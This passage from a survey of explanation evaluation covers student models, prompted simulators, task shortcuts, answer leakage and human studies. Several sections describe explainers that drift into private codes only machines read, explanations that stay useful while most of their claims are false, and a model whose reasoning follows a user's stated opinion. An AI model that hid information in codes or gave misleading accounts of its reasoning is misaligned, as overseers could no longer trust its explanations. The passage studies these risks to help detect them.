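On film reviews, 500 examples with learned explanations helped the student more than 2,000 without. On images, SMaT beat a plain average of all heads by about 0.6 points at the two smaller sizes and by almost nothing at the largest. On translation quality, SMaT performed about as well as gradient norm, though gradient norm did better at 8,400 examples. Fernandes and colleagues attribute that reversal to chance differences in which language pairs the students trained on.

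Even the film-review gain is hard to interpret. The teacher correctly labelled 91% of the reviews used to test the students, so here too the explanations may mostly have made the student better at labelling reviews. How often the student agreed with the teacher's mistakes would help settle this, but the paper gives only overall agreement.

Each student also trained alongside its own explainer, and no experiment tested a finished explainer on a new student. Some of the gain may therefore come from the two adapting to each other. The formulas also use the same symbol for the inputs used to tune the explainer and those used to compute the final score. If these were the same reviews, the comparison would favour SMaT, although an explainer with 48 weights cannot memorise much.

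### Whether people find the explanations plausible

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether the learned explanations resembled human ones. They used film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the label, and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random explainer would get 0.5. SMaT got 0.73, the average of all heads got 0.68, and the other fixed explainers got between 0.51 and 0.65. The best single head got 0.75, but identifying it required the human marks, which SMaT never used.

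Explainers that taught better also tended to agree more with people. The six explainers rank in almost the same order by AUC as by their students' scores with 1,000 reviews; only gradient norm and last-layer attention swap places.

The images had no human marks, so three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how closely they matched the way the volunteer would explain a similar decision. SMaT came first with a skill rating of 4.3, followed by the average of all heads at 0.7 and two gradient-based methods at −2.1 and −2.7. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 0.7.

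The three volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew. They did not know which method had produced which explanation, so favouritism is unlikely, and the gaps are too wide to be noise in their choices. But three people are too few to show how much others would differ. The volunteers also never predicted the teacher's output. Someone might prefer a heat map that covers the butterfly even if the teacher relied on the leaf behind it, so the study measures plausibility, not whether the explanations would help a person simulate the teacher.

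### The earlier game with written explanations

An explainer that writes text has far more freedom than one that weights 48 heads. An informal note, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, uses Bayes' rule to show what a reward for correct guesses encourages:

P(y | x, e) = [ P(e | x, y) / P(e | x) ] · P(y | x)

The fraction is the factor by which the explanation *e* multiplies the probability of the answer *y*. It is largest when *e* never accompanies any other answer. A good reason can come close to this, but a code like the one Treviso and Martins consider possible, made of full stops and commas, achieves it perfectly and is easier to learn.

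Hase and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in 2020. In their game, one T5 model answered questions and wrote explanations, and another T5 model, the simulator, predicted the answers. The explainer's reward was

r = α · p( ŷ | x, e ) − (1 − α) · p( ŷ | e )

The first probability is the one the simulator gives to the teacher's answer ŷ when it has both the input and the explanation. The second is the one it gives when it has only the explanation, and this counts against the explainer. With α = ½, an explanation that simply states the answer makes both probabilities nearly 1, so it scores about 0. If the simulator gives ŷ a probability of 0.95 with the input and 0.40 without it, the explanation scores 0.275.

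This penalty does not rule out every code. Suppose the explanation repeats the first word of the question when the answer is A and the last word when it is B. This explanation reveals the answer only when read with the question, so it would earn a high reward. A separate part of the training, in which the explainer also learned to reproduce human-written explanations, worked against such codes.

The simulator's loss has no gradient with respect to a choice of words, so Hase and colleagues tried approximating the gradient and, separately, using reinforcement learning, which makes text more likely if it earned a high reward. They applied both methods to two explainers, one that saw only the input and one that also saw the answer. The table gives the leakage-adjusted scores from the previous section, in points.

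| Dataset and explainer | Before the game | Approximate gradient | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, input only | −15.8 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
| Inference, input and answer | 4.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Commonsense, input only | −7.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| Commonsense, input and answer | −1.3 | 3.1 | −9.2 |

On the commonsense questions, the approximate gradient cut leakage from 85.6% to 75.2% for the explainer that saw the answer. But only one of the method's four score changes was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1, and those explanations still misled the simulator more than they helped it. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about its results. They also warn that such training may increase what they call pragmatic drift, in which two models come to understand each other in ways that people do not.

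### Rewarding language models for predictable answers

Reinforcement learning has since become routine for language models, and researchers have returned to the idea with much larger models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a simulator to choose training examples for the explainer. The simulator reads a description of what activates a direction inside a network and predicts how active that direction will be on various texts. The explainer is trained to imitate the description that leads to the predictions best correlated with the real activity.

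Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a language model, the teacher, more directly on the simulator's success. The explanations are the step-by-step reasoning that the teacher writes before it answers. In the main experiments, they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The simulator, a different language model, reads the reasoning and the answer and predicts what the teacher would say without the cue. The reasoning becomes a positive example for further training if the prediction is correct and a negative one if it is wrong. After a wrong prediction, the teacher rewrites the reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, up to ten times.

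The main measure, G-mean, is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator catches a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly clears a cue that did not. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On natural language inference, the share of influential cues the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the reasoning contains an argument that it was wrong, then a statement that the answer will follow the user's opinion.

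Training did not stop the model from following cues. For the teacher Qwen3-235B, it raised G-mean from 34% to 72% on ordinary cues, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against an answer, such as a label marking it incorrect.

The gains were also small on more general follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different material. Hase and Potts kept only the follow-ups on which teacher and simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer. On two of the four datasets, the advantage of having the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On the other two, the simulator improved as much without the reasoning as with it, because the teacher's answers had become easier to guess. SMaT cannot raise its score this way, since its teacher never changes. When the teacher does change, the experimenter has to measure the baseline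 again after training, or gains from more predictable answers will look like gains from better explanations.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write general rules about its own behaviour. They first taught a language model to imitate 100 biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own simulated flips. On coins left out of this second stage, the match between the stated biases and the model's flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

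In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote two or three sentences about which requests it would refuse in some category, such as hate speech. Copies of Llama, prompted to argue from different ethical theories, judged whether its actual responses followed the rule, and their average verdict was the reward. Pres and colleagues then tested the rules on 400 borderline requests with another company's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the simulator. They reported

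normalised gain = ( accuracy with explanations − accuracy without ) / ( 1 − accuracy without )

The share of the simulator's errors that the explanations remove rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to Llama's own rule. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after. A private code between copies of Llama would probably have been useless to Gemini, so these results are good evidence that the rules had real content.

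In early versions, the model often gave the rule "be safe" for every situation. The rule was arguably accurate, and the judges could hardly fault it, but it did not help anyone predict a refusal. Pres and colleagues prevented this by requiring each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also needed both requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with almost everything, so vague rules fitted its behaviour as well as precise ones.

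### What stops a private code

SMaT's explainer had little opportunity to develop a code. Its students never saw explanations at test time, so there was no reward for revealing the label. The explainer also had only a few dozen weights, the same for every input, so it could not encode a message about any particular review. It could still pass on the teacher's confidence through the shape of the attention distribution, but only if some heads already carried that information.

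Free text has no such limits, and the clearest evidence of what can go wrong comes from explainers with a slightly different reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reward was the accuracy of the reconstruction, so the text did not have to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the explainer on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalised it for moving too far from that starting point. They still expect that enough further training would produce a hidden code.

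Readable text can also be useful and false at once. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave explanations of this kind to another language model, which had to predict whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. With explanations from the four explainers Anthropic released, it achieved F1 scores between 65 and 84 out of 100. Yet the text the original model had read contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims. When Lek and colleagues trained new explainers on three models, the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, but false claims and writing faults also became more common. Rewarding the explainer for narrowing the range of possible activations, instead of pinpointing one, kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the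 growth in false claims.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more extreme case, in which the experimenters started one explainer on deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal explainer, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The experimenters suggest that most of this performance came from a few true details, such as a correct quotation of the last token. In another run, they ended every starting summary with a call to destroy Carthage, and training removed the sentence within 100 iterations. The sentence was always the same, so it carried no information. Optimisation removes text that doesn't help the model reading the explanation, but a false statement can help if it varies with the input in a regular way.

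Most remedies tie the explainer to something outside the reward. *Self-CTRL* and the natural language autoencoders both penalise drift from a starting model. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) gives the reward model extra signals about the decision process, because reward models can favour explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In two controlled settings, this made misleading explanations less likely. Another safeguard is to test the finished explanations with a different simulator, as Pres and colleagues did with Gemini, because an explainer trained against one simulator may learn something that only that simulator can use.

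A simulator trained to predict people's choices would guard against explanations written in codes that only machines can read. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small simulator on about 21,000 human decisions to predict what people will decide after reading a text and an explanation, and uses its predictions as the reward. But this simulator predicts readers' decisions rather than the model's behavior, so it cannot detect an explanation that people readily follow but that is wrong about the model.

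## Prompted language models as simulators and the shortcuts they take

Researchers must do a separate training run for each explanation method, kind of student and amount of data. They can avoid this by using a prompted simulator, which learns about the teacher only from the examples and explanations in its prompt.

A large language model can usually perform the teacher's task already. Asked how a film-review classifier will label a review containing "poorly acted", it can answer "negative" without any information about the classifier. This is the task shortcut, in which a simulator scores well by solving the task itself instead of imitating the teacher.

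### A simulation test in a prompt

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind for concept-based explanations, which describe patterns inside the teacher instead of marking words in the input. A concept method breaks the teacher's activations into recurring components, called concepts, and each is labelled with the words that activate it most. In one experiment, the teacher sorted short biographies into ten professions. One concept responded most to words such as "surgeon", "neurosurgery" and "surgery", and the explanation listed it as important for the class "surgeon".

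The simulator goes through three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It reads 20 inputs with the teacher's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts that contributed to each output.
3. It predicts the teacher's outputs on 20 new inputs, without explanations.

The teacher gets half of the 40 inputs wrong. Always giving the correct label would therefore score only about 50%.

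Running the test on 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. Among the concept methods, non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations out of parts that can only be added together, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild the activations from a few active features) and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, two standard ways of compressing data, did worse than no explanations. Two versions of Google's Gemini gave much the same ranking.

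When the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, saw the real class names, it scored no better with explanations than without them. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it began "You are a classifier" and never mentioned another model to imitate. Explanations clearly helped only when generic labels replaced the class names.

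### Small gains and high baselines

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the September 2026 paper by Poché and colleagues, repeated the experiment with six datasets and four openly available simulators, and also tested attributions and rationales. The teachers were classifiers, so a separate language model with 2 billion parameters wrote the rationales. The earlier ranking of concept methods broadly held, with sparse autoencoders first and the two compression methods near the bottom.

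The table shows how explanations changed simulation accuracy when the simulator saw the real class names. "Up" and "down" mark statistically significant changes. The concept rows cover three prompts. One gave the simulator the list of concepts for each class, another added examples, and the third also added the concepts behind each example.

| | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
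| Concepts, no examples | up | up | up | no clear change |
| Concepts and examples | up | no clear change | up | down |
| Concepts, examples and their concepts | up | up | up | down |
| Attributions | up | no clear change | no clear change | down |
| Rationales | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | down |

Even where concepts helped, the gain was generally only one to three points and varied a lot between datasets. Llama agreed with the teachers least often, and the researchers suggest it may be a weaker simulator.

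Small gains could mean that the explanations contained little of use, or that the simulators did not use them because classifying the texts directly was easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second account. Their best evidence is that simulators given only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the teacher's behaviour, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

That is a surprisingly high score when half the test cases are teacher errors. Let *a* be the share of the teacher's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and *m* the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then

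score = ½ · a + ½ · m

A simulator that always gives the true label has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7 with a = 1, a simulator has to match 40% of the teacher's errors (m = 0.4). If it misses some of the teacher's correct outputs, it has to match more of the errors. With a = 0.9, it needs m = 0.5.

A simulator without access to the teacher can still reproduce its mistakes, probably because both models misread the same ambiguous texts. One of the teachers labels emotions, and its F1 score on the full task is only 0.541. When it chooses "annoyance" for a comment that the dataset labels "anger", another model may well choose "annoyance" too. In the tests with three classes, a simulator that mislabels a text the teacher also mislabeled has only two wrong labels to choose from, and one of them is the teacher's. Over-sampling the teacher's errors therefore removes the reward for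 always being right, but it still rewards a simulator for making common mistakes.

The simulators behaved differently on IMDb film reviews, where the task is easier. Without examples, their predictions matched the true label more than 90% of the time. Across all prompts, they matched the teacher only 45% to 53% of the time, about what a simulator would score by reading the reviews and ignoring the teacher.

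Other results point the same way:

- Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged. On average, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time.
- Good and bad explanations could score alike. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Singular value decomposition offered only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods averaged 0.712.
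- The clearest gains came on the emotion labels, where the simulators did worst without explanations.

The researchers also explicitly told the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it. This generally lowered the scores, possibly because the instruction didn't show the simulators when to depart from their own judgement.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. A positive control, an explanation already known to be good, would be a useful check.

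### Hiding the class names

To block the task shortcut, both papers also ran versions that replaced label names such as "surgeon" with placeholders such as "Class_0". A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to infer the matching label from the examples and explanations.

The 2026 paper tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. If the teacher outputs "surgeon", the explanation is that the concept "surgeon" contributed. With real class names, this adds no information, and it changed the score by an insignificant 0.2 points on average. With hidden names, the explanation links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to classifying the texts itself.

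Classes-as-concepts then beat every real method. On average, it scored 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders, the next best, and 13.8 points higher than no explanations. It contains no information about how the teacher distinguishes surgeons from physicians, so the lead came from the meaning of the labels.

Withholding explanations at test time does not prevent this kind of answer leakage, because the meaning of Class_0 is the same for every input. Once the simulator learns that meaning from the explained examples, it can use it throughout the test. A trivial explanation that encodes the label of one film review, by contrast, does not help with the next review.

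The baseline also raises doubts about the gains of the real methods, since their concepts can reveal the same information. The ConSim paper prints a prompt for the biography task that gives the simulator the top words of each concept and the concepts that matter for each class. For nine of the ten professions, the profession's name is among the top words of a concept linked to it. The exception is "physician", whose concepts include "medicine" and "doctors". With these explanations, a simulator could work out most of the hidden labels without learning anything else about the teacher.

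Replacing the class names inside the explanations would not be enough either, because "teeth" identifies dentists just as well. The choice of test cases makes such clues more useful to a simulator. Half of the teacher's outputs in the full sample are errors, so the examples are a poor guide to what each label means.

Still, the result shows that the simulators could use the explanations when they had to, so a general inability to do so is unlikely to explain their small gains with real class names.

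Poché and colleagues recommend including a leakage baseline such as classes-as-concepts in any test with hidden names. They also recommend over-sampling the teacher's errors, using several simulators, favouring the more capable ones, and reporting each one's results. They advise running enough random selections of test cases for stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. The tasks should be new or hard enough that a pretrained model cannot solve them from its pretraining alone. Every such report should also include results for the prompt with only the class names, to show how much of the score a simulator can get before it learns anything about the teacher.

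The 2026 experiments used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers warn that the findings may not carry over to larger ones. A larger model might follow explanations more closely, but it would also be better at solving the task itself. GPT-4o-mini, a bigger model, also showed no gain with real class names in 2025, but nobody has run the full set of checks on a leading 2026 model.

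### Questions without a right answer

A more direct way to block the shortcut is to ask questions that have no correct answer. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) illustrate the shortcut in *ALMANACS* with a calculus example. If a teacher usually gets calculus questions right, a calculus lesson will help a simulator predict the teacher's answers, even though the lesson contains nothing about the teacher. Their benchmark therefore uses yes-or-no questions about unusual situations in twelve areas, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests.

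The questions were templates with five blanks, and some of the phrases that filled the blanks appeared only in the test. For each test question, the simulator, GPT-4, read the ten most similar training questions with the teacher's answers and, in some versions, explanations, then predicted the probability that the teacher would say yes. The score is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, so lower is better.

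The teachers were two language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one and 0.08 for the other. With four kinds of explanation, including attention and the teacher's own rationales, it scored 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.10, respectively, so none of the four reliably helped.

Unlike the 2026 replication, ALMANACS included explanations known to be informative. It replaced the teacher with a simple formula that weighted the five blanks, and provided handwritten explanations of the formula. GPT-4's score improved from 0.54 without explanations to 0.30 with a rough description of the weights and 0.16 with the weights themselves. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation of a simple rule, which makes it more likely that the other explanations were at fault. But a five-variable formula is much easier to explain than a language model.

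The same experiment suggests that GPT-4 may also have had a head start from already knowing roughly how a language model would answer such questions. Mills and colleagues also predicted the answers with logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learned from the training questions. It beat GPT-4 without explanations by a wide margin for the formula, 0.35 to 0.54, but GPT-4 was slightly ahead for the two language models. Using questions without right answers stops a simulator from scoring well by being correct, but it can still guess what a typical model would say.

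The more recent *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results, finding that models' explanations of their own answers raised other models' accuracy in predicting them by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model being explained. The explanations removed between 11% and 36.5% of the simulators' errors. The conclusion held when the researchers changed the simulators, the prompts and the baseline. They also suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, although beyond a modest level of capability, larger models were not consistently better. This may partly explain why the rationales in ALMANACS did not help, since its teachers were small models from 2023.

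### The shortcut for trained students

A trained student can take the task shortcut as well. As noted earlier, a perfect judge of reviews would match the film-review teacher of Pruthi and colleagues 93.5% of the time without imitating it. With the same symbols as before,

score = 0.935 · a + 0.065 · m

The teacher's errors have a weight of only 0.065 here, compared with 0.5 in ConSim.

The BERT-base student trained on 1,000 reviews rose from 91.5% to 93.9% with attention explanations. If it matched a third of the teacher's errors both with and without the explanations, a rise in its agreement on the other reviews from about 95.5% to 98.1% would account for the whole gain. The student would then be a better judge of reviews but no better at predicting the teacher's mistakes. The published scores cannot rule this out, but reporting *a* and *m* separately would show whether it happened.

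When people were the simulators, Pruthi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing test reviews so that the teacher had misclassified half of them. They did not want participants to confuse predicting the model with judging the review. They could have tested the trained students on the same mix.

The shortcut differs between prompted simulators and trained students. A prompted simulator usually knows the task before it reads any examples, so explanations have little room to improve its score, and this design is likely to miss useful ones. A trained student learns much of the task from the teacher's labels. Explanations can speed up that learning, so an explanation may score well because it teaches the task.

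### Reading an explanation and learning from it

In their June 2026 paper on teachers that answer questions about a passage, Hong and Roth tested both designs on the same explanations. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, the simulator predicted the teacher's answer to the second question. The prompted simulator, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, received the first question, the teacher's answer to it and, in one condition, an explanation of that answer. The trained student received no explanations at test time.

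The table shows the gain in exact matches, in percentage points, for two of the three teachers.

| Explanation | Llama, prompted | Llama, trained | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
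| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Influential text, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both the trained student and the prompted simulator, and the benefit was larger for Llama than for Mistral in both cases. Attributions that quoted the most influential sentence helped only the prompted simulator. For Mistral, the explanation that helped the student most was the reason written after the answer, which did little for the prompted simulator.

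Hong and Roth attribute the difference to what each design measures. A prompted simulator can use an explanation immediately, while a trained student has to learn something from it that carries over to new questions. Access to the passage may also have contributed. The student could read the passage during the test. Hong and Roth write that the prompted simulator could too, but the prompt templates they print include only the questions, the teacher's answer and the explanation. If the simulator, GPT-5-mini, did not see the passage, an explanation that quoted it would have supplied facts for answering the second question that the student already had.

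This cannot fully explain the gain, because the reworded versions kept much of the same information and helped far less. In a control with Llama, randomly chosen sentences from the passage added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential ones. About a quarter of the gain therefore came with any sentence from the passage, and the rest depended on which sentences were chosen.

The results here also depend on the simulator. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its step-by-step reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9.

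A simulator that sees the teacher's first answer can take another shortcut by repeating that answer. In their January 2026 study, Hong and Roth found that simulators tended to do this, and that explanations made it less common, especially when the first answer was wrong. Part of a gain from explanations can therefore come from the simulator repeating the first answer less often.

The June paper also has a control for the task shortcut. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one teacher's reasoning and asked it to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

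Those two figures come from different teachers, though, and Mistral's answers gained less from reasoning, whatever its source. Comparing figures within each column of the table below is fairer, because the teacher being predicted stays the same.

| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
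| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

A teacher's own reasoning was always the most useful, but only slightly more than another model's, adding 21.5 points on average compared with 19.6. Only about two points of the gain therefore seem specific to the teacher. The rest probably came from information about the passage, or from signs that it didn't answer the question, which would help predict any competent model. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5-mini first invents a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". It then reads in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and correctly predicts that the teacher will call the question unanswerable.

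Hong and Roth point out that leaked answers are less likely to explain the trained student's gains, since it saw no reasoning during the test. But reasoning may also have taught the student to read passages more carefully, which would bring its answers closer to those of any good reader. To test this with the same control, an experimenter could train the student on Llama's answers with Mistral's reasoning and see how much of the 15.3-point gain remains.

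## Whether a machine student can stand in for a person

Whether a student model can take a person's place in the test depends on what a researcher wants the score for. Suppose attention explanations raise a student's simulation accuracy by 2.4 points. She might conclude that

- attention explanations would also help people predict the classifier;
- people would learn more from attention than from LIME, even if their gains were larger or smaller than the student's; or
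- attention explanations contain information about the classifier that some reader can extract.

A researcher who uses student models to predict that explanations will help people needs evidence that people gain where the models gain. Claiming only that people and models would rank explanations in the same order requires weaker evidence, because the sizes of their gains can differ. A claim about the information in an explanation requires no evidence from people, but it gives no reason to expect that a person would benefit.

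### Crowdworkers in the student's place

Pruthi and colleagues tried their own test on 30 crowdworkers, split into three cohorts. Each worker read 40 film reviews with the teacher's predictions and some words marked, then guessed the teacher's predictions on 20 reviews without marks. The marks came from attention in one cohort, from LIME in another, and were random in the third.

The human cohort with random marks had the highest simulation accuracy, 75%, followed by attention at 69% and LIME at 68%. The student models had ranked attention clearly first and random marks near the bottom. But none of the differences between the human cohorts was significant (p = 0.14 for random against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

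The study was too small to confirm the student models' ranking, even if that ranking holds for people. If the cohorts had ten workers each and the p-values come from ordinary t-tests, the differences have standard errors of about 4 to 7 points, so the study would usually detect only differences of 11 to 20 points or more. Attention beat random marks by about 3 points for the BERT-base student, and detecting a gap that small with human workers would take a few hundred per cohort.

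On the same assumptions, the advantage of attention over random marks for these workers is between −14 and +2 points. Attention may help people slightly more than random marks do, but a large advantage is unlikely.

The student models also had at least 1,000 reviews to learn from, while the workers had 40. The teacher was wrong on about 6.5% of reviews in the student experiment and on half of those the workers saw. No cohort worked without explanations, so the study cannot show whether any of the marks helped.

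The teacher was wrong on half of the test reviews, so someone who judged every review correctly would match it half the time. The workers matched it 68% to 75% of the time, so they must have matched at least 36% to 50% of its errors. They may have learned the teacher's habits, or they may have misread the same ambiguous reviews. A group of workers who saw no examples would have helped to separate these explanations, as would a student model trained on the same 40 reviews and tested on the same 20.

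Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people can't learn enough from a few fixed examples, and suggest letting participants query the teacher on inputs of their choice. That might well help people, but the student models would need the same freedom for the comparison to be fair.

### Three researchers play the simulator

Hase and colleagues compared people and machines item by item. Three of the researchers did the same task as their T5 simulator on 600 items from the commonsense questions and the natural language inference data. People had written some of the explanations and a T5 model the others. For each item, one researcher guessed the output from the input alone, another from the explanation alone, and the third from both. Unlike the simulator, the researchers had no training phase.

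Human simulators agreed fairly well with T5 about which explanations leak the answer (a rank correlation of 0.53), but less about whether an explanation helped (0.29). The table counts items by the explanation's effect on each simulator.

| | Misled the researchers | Made no difference to them | Helped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled T5 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| Made no difference to T5 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
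| Helped T5 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Explanations had the same effect on T5 and the researchers for 59% of items. If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would still match on 49%, because explanations so often made no difference. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the researchers. The others often didn't help because the researchers could already guess the output from the input.

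The disagreements about leakage matter because the adjusted score gives half its weight to explanations that T5 classed as not leaking the answer. The researchers could tell the answer from 87 of those 214 explanations (41%).

Student models and people can agree weakly on single items and still rank explanation methods the same way, because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of items. Hase and colleagues found a systematic disagreement, which does not cancel out. People were better at simulating people, and models were better at simulating models, by 12.8 points on average. They call this pragmatic drift, which was also their concern about training two models together.

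One of the paper's main results could have been inflated because the explainer and the simulator used to score it were both T5 models. The T5 explainer's explanations came close to human ones on the adjusted score, with 10.3 points against 14.7 on the commonsense questions and 6.7 against 4.3 on inference.

The researchers were not typical users either, since they knew the purpose of the experiment. Their guesses matched the datasets' labels only 70% and 72% of the time, which limits how closely any simulator could agree with them.

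Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowdworkers, on a five-point scale. Workers preferred explanations that gave away the answer. On the inference data, explanations that let T5 guess the output averaged 3.21, while the others averaged 3.02. The ratings did not match how the explanations affected T5. Of the explanations that gave away the answer in these same data, those that helped T5 averaged 3.18, those that made no difference averaged 3.25, and those that misled it averaged 2.96.

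This is not strong evidence against the machine's score, because ratings in Hase and Bansal's study did not predict even people's success at simulation.

### Training on what a participant would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimEvals, which trains models to fit a planned user study. The researcher first chooses a practical use for explanations and a question with a known right answer. She then trains a separate model, called an agent, for each explanation method, using the information that participants would see. Explanation methods whose agents do well go into the user study. SimEvals is meant to screen explanations before a study with people, and its designers say it should not replace one.

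The agent was tested on three tasks. In one, it had to predict the output of an income classifier, as in Hase and Bansal's study. In another, it saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to determine whether a pricing model would give a longer piece a higher price. In the third, it had to detect whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced the missing ages of some high earners.

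The table compares the agents with people. The human figures for the income classifier come from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two uses, the researchers recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The agents in the first two uses trained on 16 examples. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, and these curves serve as the explanation.

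| Use | Explanation | Agent (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the income classifier | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 89.2 | 75.8 ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 ± 6.9 |
| Predict the effect of more length | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |
| Detect the faulty data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 ± 11.5 |
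| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 ± 5.2 |

In both of the new user studies, people did clearly better with the explanations that had given the agents a large lead. These results are the best evidence so far that a machine can rank explanation methods as people would.

The furniture example shows why the gap was so large. Half of the pricing models approximated a function of the form

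price = 30 + (height − a)² − (length − b)²

and the other half used the same function with the signs of the two squares reversed. Here *a* and *b* changed from item to item, so nobody could memorise the answers. Take a piece whose length is 1 above *b*. Its length term is −1, and the average over the range of lengths is about −8.3, so SHAP gives length a score of about +7.3. Yet making the piece longer lowers the price. LIME fits a straight line near the item, so the sign of its weight for length is the answer to the question. The agent found this rule within a few examples. Many participants also found it, but not all.

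An agent's accuracy does not predict how accurate people will be. With LIME, the agent answered 94.5% of the furniture questions correctly and people answered 69.4%. An agent learns what a positive importance score means only from feedback, whereas people bring their own interpretation. In pilot studies, the instructions described a positive score as contributing to a high price, and several participants followed what they took to be the suggested strategy instead of learning from feedback, so the researchers shortened the instructions. They also limited the furniture data to two measurements because pilot participants had struggled with three or more. The agreement between agents and people was therefore found on a task that the researchers had simplified so that people could do it.

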